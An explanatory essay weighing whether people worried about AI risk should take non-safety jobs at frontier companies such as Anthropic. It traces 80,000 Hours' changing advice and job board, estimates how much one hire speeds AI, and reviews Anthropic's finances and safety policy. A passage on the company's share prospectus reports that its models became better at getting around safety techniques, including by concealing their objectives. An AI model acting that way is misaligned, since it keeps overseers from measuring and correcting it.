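# Should safety-minded people take product, engineering or sales jobs at safety-focused AI companies?

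## What the jobs are, and what 80,000 Hours advises

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are offered jobs at the companies that build it. Most jobs at those companies are ordinary ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needs people to sell Claude to businesses, decide what its products should do and write the software behind them. A candidate who worries about AI has to judge whether taking such a job would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Some people who share the worry think these jobs mainly speed up AI development and intensify a commercial race. Others think the jobs strengthen a company that is more careful than its rivals, teach useful skills and put conscientious people inside the company.

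Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier AI companies, meaning they build the most capable general AI models. Much of the argument about working for them has taken place within effective altruism, a movement that Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* summarizes as encouraging people to do the "most good" with their money and skills. The movement has its own careers service, 80,000 Hours. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), its founders set it up in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in an average working life. It publishes free advice, talks to people one-to-one and runs a job board. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to AI risk, a choice it described at the time as "taking a bet".

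80,000 Hours addresses this question mainly in a long career review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Since 2023, it has changed its advice in the review and on its job board a good deal, almost always towards more caution.

### Sorting jobs by purpose

Job titles are a poor guide to how a job affects safety. An account executive at Anthropic finds business customers and negotiates contracts to bring in revenue. An engineer who trains the next Claude model does capabilities work, which is research or engineering meant to make AI models more powerful. Both hold non-safety roles, even if the engineer uses the same tools as the safety researchers. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) holds a safety role, which is a job whose direct purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

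Product managers can have safety or non-safety roles. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a listings site, advertised an Anthropic vacancy for a "Product Manager, Safeguards Generalist" at $305,000 to $385,000 a year. In this safety role, the product manager leads the design and release of safeguards for Anthropic's models, builds tests and detection systems, and works with the research, policy and enforcement teams. A product manager who decides which features a Claude coding tool should offer may have nearly the same title but a non-safety role.

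80,000 Hours divides the jobs in much the same way. It counts as safety work alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), some policy and governance research, writing company rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It thinks the overwhelming majority of the other jobs contribute to acceleration, meaning they bring forward the date at which very powerful AI exists. Engineers do this directly, while salespeople, marketers and fundraisers do it indirectly by making the company richer and more successful.

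Some jobs are hard to classify as safety or non-safety work. An operations manager who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company has no safety title, but 80,000 Hours guesses that such jobs are often helpful. The organisation has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for something else. Someone who applied to work on safeguards and is offered a job on enterprise features should treat that as a new decision.

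The distinction matters because the value of a safety role depends less on the employer. A person in a safety role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is good however irresponsible their owner is, but it thinks the opposite about working in communications. An account executive affects the world almost entirely by helping the company succeed, so if that success is bad for the world, doing the job well makes things worse.

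### When the job board listed non-safety roles

In the first version of the review, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". It declined to say which was best because the people it had consulted disagreed substantially. For people early in their careers, it put most weight on career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make a person's later work more useful. On this view, a junior employee probably has little effect on the world, good or bad, so what they learn matters more.

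Even then, 80,000 Hours told readers to avoid certain positions unless they "feel awesome" about the company being a force for good. It named engineering that makes training very large models more efficient, and guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were "somewhat likely to be harmful". It did not name product design, human resources or operations. It regarded advancing AI capabilities in general as probably harmful, but thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. To inform this advice, it had asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to capabilities work. The 11 who replied disagreed with each other.

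The job board's standards were looser than the review's. In May 2023 a critic wrote privately to 80,000 Hours, objecting that the board listed Anthropic jobs for a technical product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian", and an IT support job at OpenAI. A banner described the jobs on the board as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. Staff removed one of the OpenAI listings, a software engineering job that now looked closer to capabilities work than it had in the advertisement they first received. Nine months later the critic found similar jobs still listed and complained publicly.

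Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, answered in February 2024. He said that working at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. His defence was about what the employee would gain, and he did not argue that selling or improving the product was itself good for the world. The critic replied that some people would gain skills and connections, but in exchange 80,000 Hours would be helping the companies grow commercially. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of either effect.

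### The argument over OpenAI's listings

In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, resigned and cited a lack of support. OpenAI dissolved the team. In May it also emerged that the company had used departing employees' shares as leverage to make them sign agreements not to criticise it, as 80,000 Hours recounts. Within about a month the 80,000 Hours job board had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

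A writer on AI risk who posts under the name Raemon thought that was not enough, and argued in July 2024 that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power and, as far as Raemon could tell, delivered nowhere near that. Its secrecy agreements made it hard for outsiders to learn what happened inside the company. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly misled the board, and several former employees doubted that the company's safety culture was on track to handle much more powerful systems. Raemon accepted that a few people with a clear plan and strong nerves might still do good there, but objected that a public job board sends people who have neither. Raemon also thought the job board should drop Anthropic, but conceded that the case was "somewhat less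 clear".

The manager of the job board agreed with much of this. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. But he said that the board exists to show people jobs in which they can work on an important problem or prepare to do so, and that 80,000 Hours did not think of it as endorsing organisations. He argued that even a reckless company should have good security staff, because the world is better off if its models do not leak.

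Several people answered that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intended. The organisation's brand is about doing good through work, and some of that reputation carries over to the jobs it lists. One commenter pointed out that nobody needs a job board to learn that OpenAI exists, so a listing mainly adds implied approval. The same commenter suspected that disclaimers could backfire, because readers might reason that 80,000 Hours would list such a dangerous job only if it were extraordinarily valuable. Another proposed splitting the board in two, with one part for employers that 80,000 Hours is happy to endorse and another for everything else. One participant objected to treating readers as unsophisticated and would rather the board describe bad employers bluntly than leave them out.

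A survey could show how readers interpret a listing. The person who proposed the split board said they would be surprised if fewer than one in ten readers saw a listing as an endorsement, and that such a result would make them think better of the current approach. No one had such a figure, but the manager did rewrite the disclaimers after the exchange.

Raemon pointed out that sorting jobs by purpose is also difficult because the company writes the job description. Raemon gave a 60% chance that a job OpenAI advertised for alignment researchers was closer to capabilities work with some safety language attached, and asked how 80,000 Hours would ever notice. The manager said he went mainly by what the team was for, and that he would change his mind if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or if its stated goal became less about safety. A candidate can apply the same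 test to a job at Anthropic with "safeguards" in the title.

The manager could defend the job separately from the employer because a security engineer does good even at a bad company. That isn't true of an account executive, so an adviser who recommends that job for its effect on the world has to believe in the company. The participants did not point out this consequence for product and sales jobs.

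### From August 2024 to November 2026

By then 80,000 Hours was already rewriting its review. In a note introducing the new version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said that work on it had begun in May because the past year's events had made the organisation more concerned about these companies. The overall verdict was still "it's complicated".

The biggest change for candidates outside safety was a longer list of jobs to avoid. 80,000 Hours now recommended avoiding jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations, along with engineering aimed at more powerful models. As in 2023, it made an exception for readers who trusted the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

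80,000 Hours wrote that if a company is responsible enough, boosting it generally would be very helpful, even through a job that has nothing to do with risk. Anthropic makes a similar case for its own jobs. But 80,000 Hours advised candidates to be hard to convince, and to give more weight to costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, than to company statements. It said they should also discount the enthusiasm of their future colleagues, most of whom will be honest but all of whom were selected for believing in the company. It rejected the idea that harmful work doesn't matter because someone else would do it anyway, and told anyone who does join to stay ready to quit.

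It also named alternatives: government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute; nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities; and AI companies that build useful products, for example in medicine, without advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Working at one of these companies is the closest substitute for someone with product or software engineering experience, and it avoids most of the acceleration problem.

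80,000 Hours kept tightening its job board's policy after the review stopped changing. In a later exchange, the board's manager said the policy was not to post capabilities jobs at frontier companies. He also rejected two arguments that people sometimes make for taking a harmful job. 80,000 Hours would not list a job it thought harmful in the hope that someone who found it through the board would do less damage than the next applicant, which he called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not list a job in which a person could do good only by doing the work badly.

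In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* described an "all-hands-on-deck situation" in which AI could transform the world within five years, and announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board did not resume listing Anthropic's commercial jobs. On 11 November it showed 39 openings at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, and labelled all three as safety, policy and security roles only.

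By 24 November the Anthropic figure was 38, and 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page carried a much harsher warning than anything in the review. It says the frontier companies are speeding towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), which could lead to people rapidly losing control, and "we think this is gambling with our future." The page advises readers to take even a safety role only if they have a confident case for its effect on safety, have compared it with their other options and have discussed it with other people. It lists no jobs for account executives, general product managers or model-training engineers, and says of Anthropic's other vacancies only that 80,000 Hours is confident in recommending safety and security work.

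The job board refers readers to the career review for its fuller reasoning, but the review's advice is older. As of September 2026, the review still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update. Staff had added newer links and names, but its survey of the companies still began "As of summer 2024". In the review, 80,000 Hours describes some safety roles as probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere and accepts sales jobs for people who trust the company, whereas on the board it treats a safety role as needing a special justification. It has not withdrawn the exception for trusted companies, but it describes the whole group as gambling with the future, so it is hard to see how it could expect many readers to meet that exception. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* is another sign that 80,000 Hours has become less favourable to work at these companies. In September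 2026 its menu offered nine AI-focused career paths, none of them work at a frontier company as such.

Under the July 2026 policy, the board still lists junior jobs in global health, partly because people who take them develop skills and habits useful for later AI work. The review rates the career capital from frontier companies among the best for someone heading into AI safety, so if learning were all that counted, Anthropic's junior product jobs would be listed too. Their absence suggests that 80,000 Hours now gives more weight to the harm a person might do while learning, and that Hilton's February 2024 argument no longer determines what it lists.

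80,000 Hours has a different message for people who already work at these companies. Its 2026 page *What should you do next?* invites staff at frontier companies, including those in engineering and operations, to come for advice, saying they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Encouraging insiders to use the position they have is consistent with telling outsiders to think hard before joining.

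### The advisers' own ties

The funding of 80,000 Hours is relevant to candidates who rely on this advice. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote to its review that Holden Karnofsky cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It includes the footnote because the review recommends an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. The recommendation appears in the passage on how such a company could be a force for good, and the case for taking a product or sales job depends most on that part of the argument.

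People also move between these organisations. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving Coefficient Giving (until then called Open Philanthropy), where he had led a research team, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours links to his post as reading for people who face a similar choice. Readers also cannot check which of the experts behind the 2023 review had a stake in the companies, because 80,000 Hours published their answers anonymously. The critic of the early listings had specifically warned against relying on researchers paid by the technology industry.

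Outside critics see these ties as part of a larger pattern. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) also argues that effective altruists are too willing to let AI take over the future, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult and expects Anthropic's IPO to send billions of dollars into the movement. If that is right, many organisations that advise people about Anthropic will have a financial interest in the company's success.

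80,000 Hours' advice is the best reply to the suspicion that it recruits on behalf of its funder's family. Since 2023 it has taken Anthropic's commercial jobs off its board, told readers to avoid them by default, and attached a warning to the safety jobs that remain. That record would be very odd if it were recruiting for the family. It also publishes the family connection.

Subtler influence is harder to rule out. The exception for a company the reader trusts has survived every revision, and in 2024 Anthropic was best placed to benefit from it, because 80,000 Hours pointed readers to AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on safety, where Anthropic had the highest score. An adviser with no connection to Anthropic might also have kept the exception, since the reasoning behind it is sound if such a company exists, so readers cannot tell from outside whether connections to Anthropic influenced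 the advice. Before accepting an offer, they would do well to discuss it with at least one person who has no shares in Anthropic, no relatives there and no funder with either.

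## Estimating how much one hire speeds up AI

Most non-safety roles at a frontier AI company bring powerful AI at least slightly closer. Nobody has measured whether any particular job does so by minutes or by weeks, and the difference matters a great deal to a candidate. A candidate can still estimate it roughly by considering how the job speeds up AI, guessing how much of the work someone else would have done anyway, and calculating one person's contribution to a company of thousands.

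### How engineers and salespeople speed AI up

The strictest critics always tell software engineers not to take these jobs. They think that frontier AI companies mainly produce research that makes models more capable, that this research brings smarter-than-human machines sooner, and that no company is on track to control them. An engineer can contribute directly to this research by finding a better way to train a model, or by keeping thousands of chips running without interruption so that researchers can run more experiments on the same hardware.

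A salesperson's work takes longer to speed up AI. If an account executive signs a bank as a customer, the bank's payments help Anthropic pay for more of the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Growing revenue also attracts investors. Rivals who see the growth may spend more to catch up, as one critic of the 80,000 Hours job board thought Google had done in response to OpenAI. A product manager has the same kinds of effect by making Claude worth paying for.

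The hire could also slow rival companies. 80,000 Hours points out that progress at one company may speed up others through racing, leaks and shared findings, but that the companies also compete for limited computing power, talent and investment. If the bank would otherwise have signed with OpenAI, the account executive has mostly moved money from one frontier company to another, but if it would have bought no AI, the industry has more to spend. Two salespeople with the same sales figures can therefore speed up AI by quite different amounts.

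Much of the critics' case is about safety researchers and doesn't apply to sales or product staff. They argue that companies turn safety work into better products. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which began as safety research and made chatbots marketable. They also think safety research gives companies an excuse to keep building larger models. These arguments are replies to people who believe that taking a safety role keeps them from contributing to harm. An account executive's job is to help the business, so nobody needs to show that the work might have that effect. The critics' claim about what the companies are for does apply to commercial staff, and it is a stronger objection to their jobs because they do no safety research that might offset it.

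The same critics don't object to people earning a living by making AI useful. Their advice is about work that brings superintelligence closer. One commenter took this to mean that it's fine for engineers to work at companies that build ordinary AI products, but not as product engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The commenter thought product engineers there have too much initiative to avoid furthering the company's central mission.

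### Which jobs matter most

80,000 Hours thought in 2024 that scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) probably did the most to speed up AI, and that better algorithms and data might also matter a lot. It ranked fine-tuning and building applications lower because they do less for the next generation of models, though it noted that good products attract investment.

This ranking now needs changing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to training figures that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute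 had typically been too high. A researcher who discovers a more efficient training method therefore probably speeds up AI more than an engineer who only makes training runs bigger.

Sales staff can still speed up AI by bringing in money for chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is research work by people or AI and compute is the computing power available for experiments. On that formula, 1% more computing power gives about 0.45% more progress, nearly as much as the 0.55% or so from 1% more labour.

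The low rank for work done after a model's initial training is now the most outdated part of the ranking. Kaplan describes how reinforcement learning, which follows that training, teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Models that write code now speed up AI research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power too. On either estimate, an engineer who improves Claude as a coding agent, unlike one who improves the billing page, is improving a tool that Anthropic's own researchers use.

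### What AI agents do to the value of a hire

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by Anthropic, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company's engineers were committing code (saving changes to the shared codebase) about five times as often as in December 2025. To separate the effect of AI agents from other causes, they compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that output rose after adoption. Engineers later deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by hand.

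A fivefold increase in commits overstates the increase in progress. Wilmers and colleagues, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), caution that "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact," and add that the staff who took up the tools weren't a random group. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studied 718 firms and found that code review limited some of the gains from agents because reviews took longer and more of the updates needed revision. METR's doubling is probably a better guide to how much of the extra output ends up in the models.

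Sales per representative rose as well, and here too Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees as they adopted the tools. One account executive estimated that Claude had automated about 20% of routine work, and another interviewee had time for 30% more client meetings. But demand for Claude was surging at the same time, so the person who closed a deal may not have caused it. Anthropic was receiving tens of thousands of sales enquiries a month, more than its staff could answer, so it built an AI agent that answers questions and takes buyers through to checkout. Customers the agent passes to staff become serious prospects more than twice as often as those who used the old form. A representative's record now looks better partly because software has sorted the customers. One engineer built the initial version of the agent in a few weeks, and may well have done more for revenue than a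 typical account executive does in a year.

Agents could make an extra employee matter less or more, but they seem to make experienced people matter more. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, yet about 80% of the time in the agents' sessions was spent waiting for a person. Someone who can direct agents well adds their own work and also gets more out of agents that would otherwise sit idle. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, so the idle time may overstate the shortage of people. Hochstein also highlights a ratio of seventeen engineers to each product manager. A product manager's good or bad choices affect many people's work, and a headcount doesn't measure that effect.

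The effect is the opposite for beginners. Around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire less, and the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. If a junior engineer turns down an offer, the company may give the work to Claude.

### The replacement effect

The replacement effect is the part of a worker's output that someone else in the job would have produced anyway. A candidate can estimate the rest with three guesses. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from data on a real vacancy.

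Suppose the candidate would produce 1.1 units of work a year and the next-best applicant 1.0. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the company would otherwise fill the post. If it would, hiring the candidate adds only the difference of 0.1. If it wouldn't, hiring the candidate adds the full 1.1. The expected addition is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.30 of a worker.

In a company of 5,000 people whose progress is proportional to its staff, 0.30 of a worker raises the pace by 0.006%. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company gets about 32 minutes further each year than it otherwise would have. Other guesses give other answers:

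| Candidate's output (next applicant = 1.0) | Chance the post is filled anyway | Workers added | Extra company progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 0.10 | 11 minutes |
| 1.1 | 80% | 0.30 | 32 minutes |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.60 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 1.1 | 0% | 1.10 | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.20 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 0.9 | 100% | −0.10 | 11 minutes lost |

80,000 Hours gives the replacement effect little weight. It argues that an offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so an extra good applicant means more work gets done. The example already includes both effects. Of the 0.30, 0.08 comes from being better than the next applicant and 0.22 from the chance that the post would have stayed empty, so the shortage of talent matters more. Anthropic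 tripled its staff in a year, and hiring in sales, finance and recruiting outpaced technical hiring. A company growing that fast may hire every good applicant it finds, in which case 80% is too high an estimate of the chance that someone else would have filled the post.

80,000 Hours also thinks the replacement effect is usually too hard to model to treat as an important factor, which is a good reason to distrust any single row of the table. The range is still informative because every estimate is a few hours or less.

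The calculation leaves out several things that could move the answer outside that range. Some employees contribute far more than others, and a researcher who does the work of ten average employees would raise the estimate from 32 minutes to more than five hours. If the displaced applicant takes an otherwise empty job at OpenAI, the industry gains nearly a whole worker and most of the replacement discount disappears. Rivals may also speed up in response to Anthropic's progress. AI agents would lower the estimate. If Claude would do half a worker's job in a post left empty, the 0.30 falls to 0.20 and the 32 minutes to 21.

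For a salesperson, the largest unknown is how much revenue depends on the sales team. Suppose there are 500 salespeople, revenue rises in proportion to their number, and research computing power rises in proportion to revenue. Adding 0.30 of a salesperson then raises computing power by 0.06%. By Tadepalli's formula, that adds about 2 hours 20 minutes of progress a year, more than the average employee adds in the first example. If nine-tenths of the added sales would have happened anyway, the figure drops to 14 minutes. An account executive who negotiates large contracts that might otherwise have fallen through is closer to the higher figure than one who processes orders from customers who had already decided to buy.

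Even a few minutes matter to someone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose the hire brings powerful AI forward by ten minutes worldwide, and a full extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss from those ten minutes is about 1,500 lives. The size of the company doesn't settle the matter, because the estimate would be zero if an extra year achieved nothing, and a benefit if a careful company's lead made the world safer.

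The critics accept that one engineer may add little beyond what the next would, but they wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on that engineer not being too good at the job. They also ask candidates who say "better me than someone else" what they would do for safety that the next applicant wouldn't. A safety researcher can at least try to answer, but an account executive would have to point to something outside the job description.

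### Career capital as a justification

Some people accept that the job does a little harm and take it for what they will learn. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made this argument for capabilities work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher increases the field by 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what this person could later do for safety, with new knowledge and a better position to influence decisions, was likely to be worth much more. The argument relied on the belief that speeding up AI a little today matters little for safety compared with being well placed when the critical period arrives.

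By the earlier arithmetic, a 1/6,000 share is about 88 minutes of the field's progress a year, before allowing for replacement. But a typical conference author has far less computing power than a researcher at Anthropic, so 1/6,000 is too low for anyone at the frontier. It is also little help in estimating a salesperson's effect, because salespeople don't write papers.

The harm adds up when many people follow this advice. If 500 readers each added 0.30 of a worker to the company of 5,000, they would together move it forward by about 11 days a year. That harm shouldn't be treated as zero just because each person's share is small. The adviser partly recognized this, saying that the argument didn't apply to big actors such as significant labs or funders, but a careers service with a large readership is arguably a big actor too. The career capital is also multiplied by 500, though, so a trade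 that is good for one person can still be good for all of them.

80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use the same reasoning to excuse unethical acts. It thinks there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if somebody else would do it. But it thinks a rule against ever causing harm as part of a plan to do more good is too dogmatic. It recommends looking hard for somewhere else to learn the same things.

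How much a candidate would gain depends on the job. 80,000 Hours values this experience highly, but the critics argue that anyone a frontier company would hire as a machine-learning researcher can already do useful research elsewhere, and that these companies offer little mentorship. Their argument is stronger now that Anthropic has turned away from hiring junior technical staff, because the engineers it hires mostly have less left to learn. Outside the technical departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of new hires in 2026. A junior salesperson would learn how the industry works and meet people in it, but would learn little of what alignment research requires. 80,000 Hours also warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone who still holds shares in a company they oversee.

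The job may also change after someone accepts it. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a product design team at Anthropic that wrote greetings and other short texts for the website until AI took over the writing. The team then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Such changes can be good for learning, but someone who accepts a job far from the models may be working on them a year later, and the estimate of harm should include that possibility.

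### Whether delay makes later progress more dangerous

All these estimates are based on the assumption that bringing AI forward is harmful. According to the hardware-overhang argument, it isn't always, because steady progress now is safer than a pause followed by a sudden jump. As 80,000 Hours explains it, the world's stock of computing power may keep growing even if other AI progress slows. When researchers eventually catch up, they would have far more hardware to use, and capabilities could jump. Society would then have less time to adapt, and safety researchers would have less time to work with models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous themselves.

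OpenAI has made a similar case for developing AI quickly and releasing it along the way. 80,000 Hours notes that Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing-power ventures undermined the company's use of this argument, though not the argument itself.

The overhang argument is a poor defence of a sales job. The overhang grows only if hardware accumulates regardless of what AI companies do, and their revenue now pays for much of the hardware. An account executive who brings in money for chips therefore adds to the stock that is dangerous according to the argument. The argument better supports work on algorithms, which uses existing hardware more fully and leaves less room for a sudden jump. But algorithmic work is also where a single person can speed AI up most, so an engineer who relies on this defence needs to be fairly confident that slower progress now would mean a jump later.

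## Judging whether the company's success makes AI safer

Whether an account executive's two hours of extra progress a year do good or harm depends on the company. Anthropic's case for itself has four steps:

1. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so it is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. The best safety research needs the most capable models.
3. Those models cost so much that their developer needs revenue from products.
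4. A careful company at the frontier can raise its rivals' standards and inform governments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the core of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and he thinks this matters enormously in "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists among the company's goals solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law".

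Sales and product staff matter to the third step of the argument because they bring in the revenue. This doesn't mean that every job at Anthropic reduces risk. The case for any commercial job depends on all four steps, so it is weaker than its weakest step. Someone who gives each step an independent 80% chance of being right should give the whole argument about 41%.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

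If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would carry on. Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic to work on Claude's character, thinks a company could justify trying to develop superintelligence only on the ground that somebody else would do it anyway, because the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He thinks a better solution in principle is for governments and companies to coordinate so that nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely.

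Powerful AI would arrive without Anthropic, but it could arrive earlier or later. Amodei's essay calls for pacing the frontier and proposes principles for legislation, so he evidently believes that people can change the speed. If they can, Anthropic still has to count its own acceleration of AI as a harm.

### Frontier models and the money to build them

80,000 Hours points out that safety researchers at leading AI companies may get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would elsewhere. Frontier models can also reduce some risks directly. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to the *Public Benefit Report* that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Making Claude good at that is partly product work. But Anthropic acknowledges that attackers also use AI to find flaws,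 so the number doesn't show whether defenders or attackers have gained more.

The same models are making safety research harder to trust. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes what Anthropic told investors in its October share prospectus. Anthropic said that Claude does a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model (one that doesn't do what its developers intend) could undermine that work. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure alignment. Researchers need frontier models to find such problems, but the problems grow as companies build more capable models.

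Anthropic's prospectus shows that frontier models are expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 12 years of revenue to cover the commitments, so it is counting on a lot of growth.

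It isn't short of money now, though. Its revenue exceeds its computing costs (Parekh 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s S-1*). Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of that before its stock-market listing in November brought in more. The money from a deal that an account executive closes today will therefore probably support growth the company has already promised to pay for, rather than save a safety team from closure. Those promises also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, because it must pay for the computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell.

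Some of that growth is in the work that worries critics most. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without achieving it. 80,000 Hours describes this development as gambling with the future.

A candidate would want to know how much of each extra dollar goes to safety, but there seems to be no public figure for safety's share of Anthropic's staff, spending or computing power. If the share were 10%, an account executive who brought in $10 million would pay for $1 million of safety work and $9 million of everything else, and would have to believe that the $1 million did more good than the $9 million did harm. A candidate could reasonably ask for the real figure at an interview. A record of past spending would be better evidence than a promise, since OpenAI's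 superalignment team reportedly never received the 20% of computing power it was promised.

### Whether rivals follow Anthropic's lead

People at Anthropic and elsewhere use "race to the top" to mean that a careful company at the frontier can push its rivals to adopt better safety practices. The main evidence for this is the responsible scaling policy Anthropic published in 2023, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Within about a year, OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced both.

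The timing is consistent with Anthropic having influenced its rivals, but governments and safety researchers were also pressing the companies to explain how they would handle dangerous models, so the rivals might have written similar frameworks anyway. A company can also publish a framework without giving up much. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if rivals had delayed a profitable model because Anthropic had delayed one.

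Anthropic has since loosened its own policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, traces the changes. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an independent group that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"). SaferAI cut the score again a year later, to 1.7. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

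The newsletter notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at each step, and suggests that money weakened the policy. That is weak evidence by itself, because the valuation was rising the whole time and any change would have come at a higher one. Carlsmith had not studied the revisions in detail and thought some might be reasonable, but he thought they showed the limits of any voluntary policy that a company can rewrite as competition grows.

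The current policy mainly commits Anthropic to telling people what it is doing. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regularly reports on the risks from its models, and sometimes has outside experts review those reports. Disclosure has become more detailed in some ways. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both released and unreleased models, and explains why the company thinks severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and why it could be wrong. It also records new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop biological and chemical weapons, only six months after the previous rewrite.

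Anthropic does meet some of its goals. One, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build a system that finds ways around Claude's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. However, it judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to hold back any product.

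If Anthropic's example led rivals to adopt safety frameworks, it may also lead them to weaken those frameworks. A rival that wants to drop its own promise to pause can now point out that the most safety-focused company has done the same.

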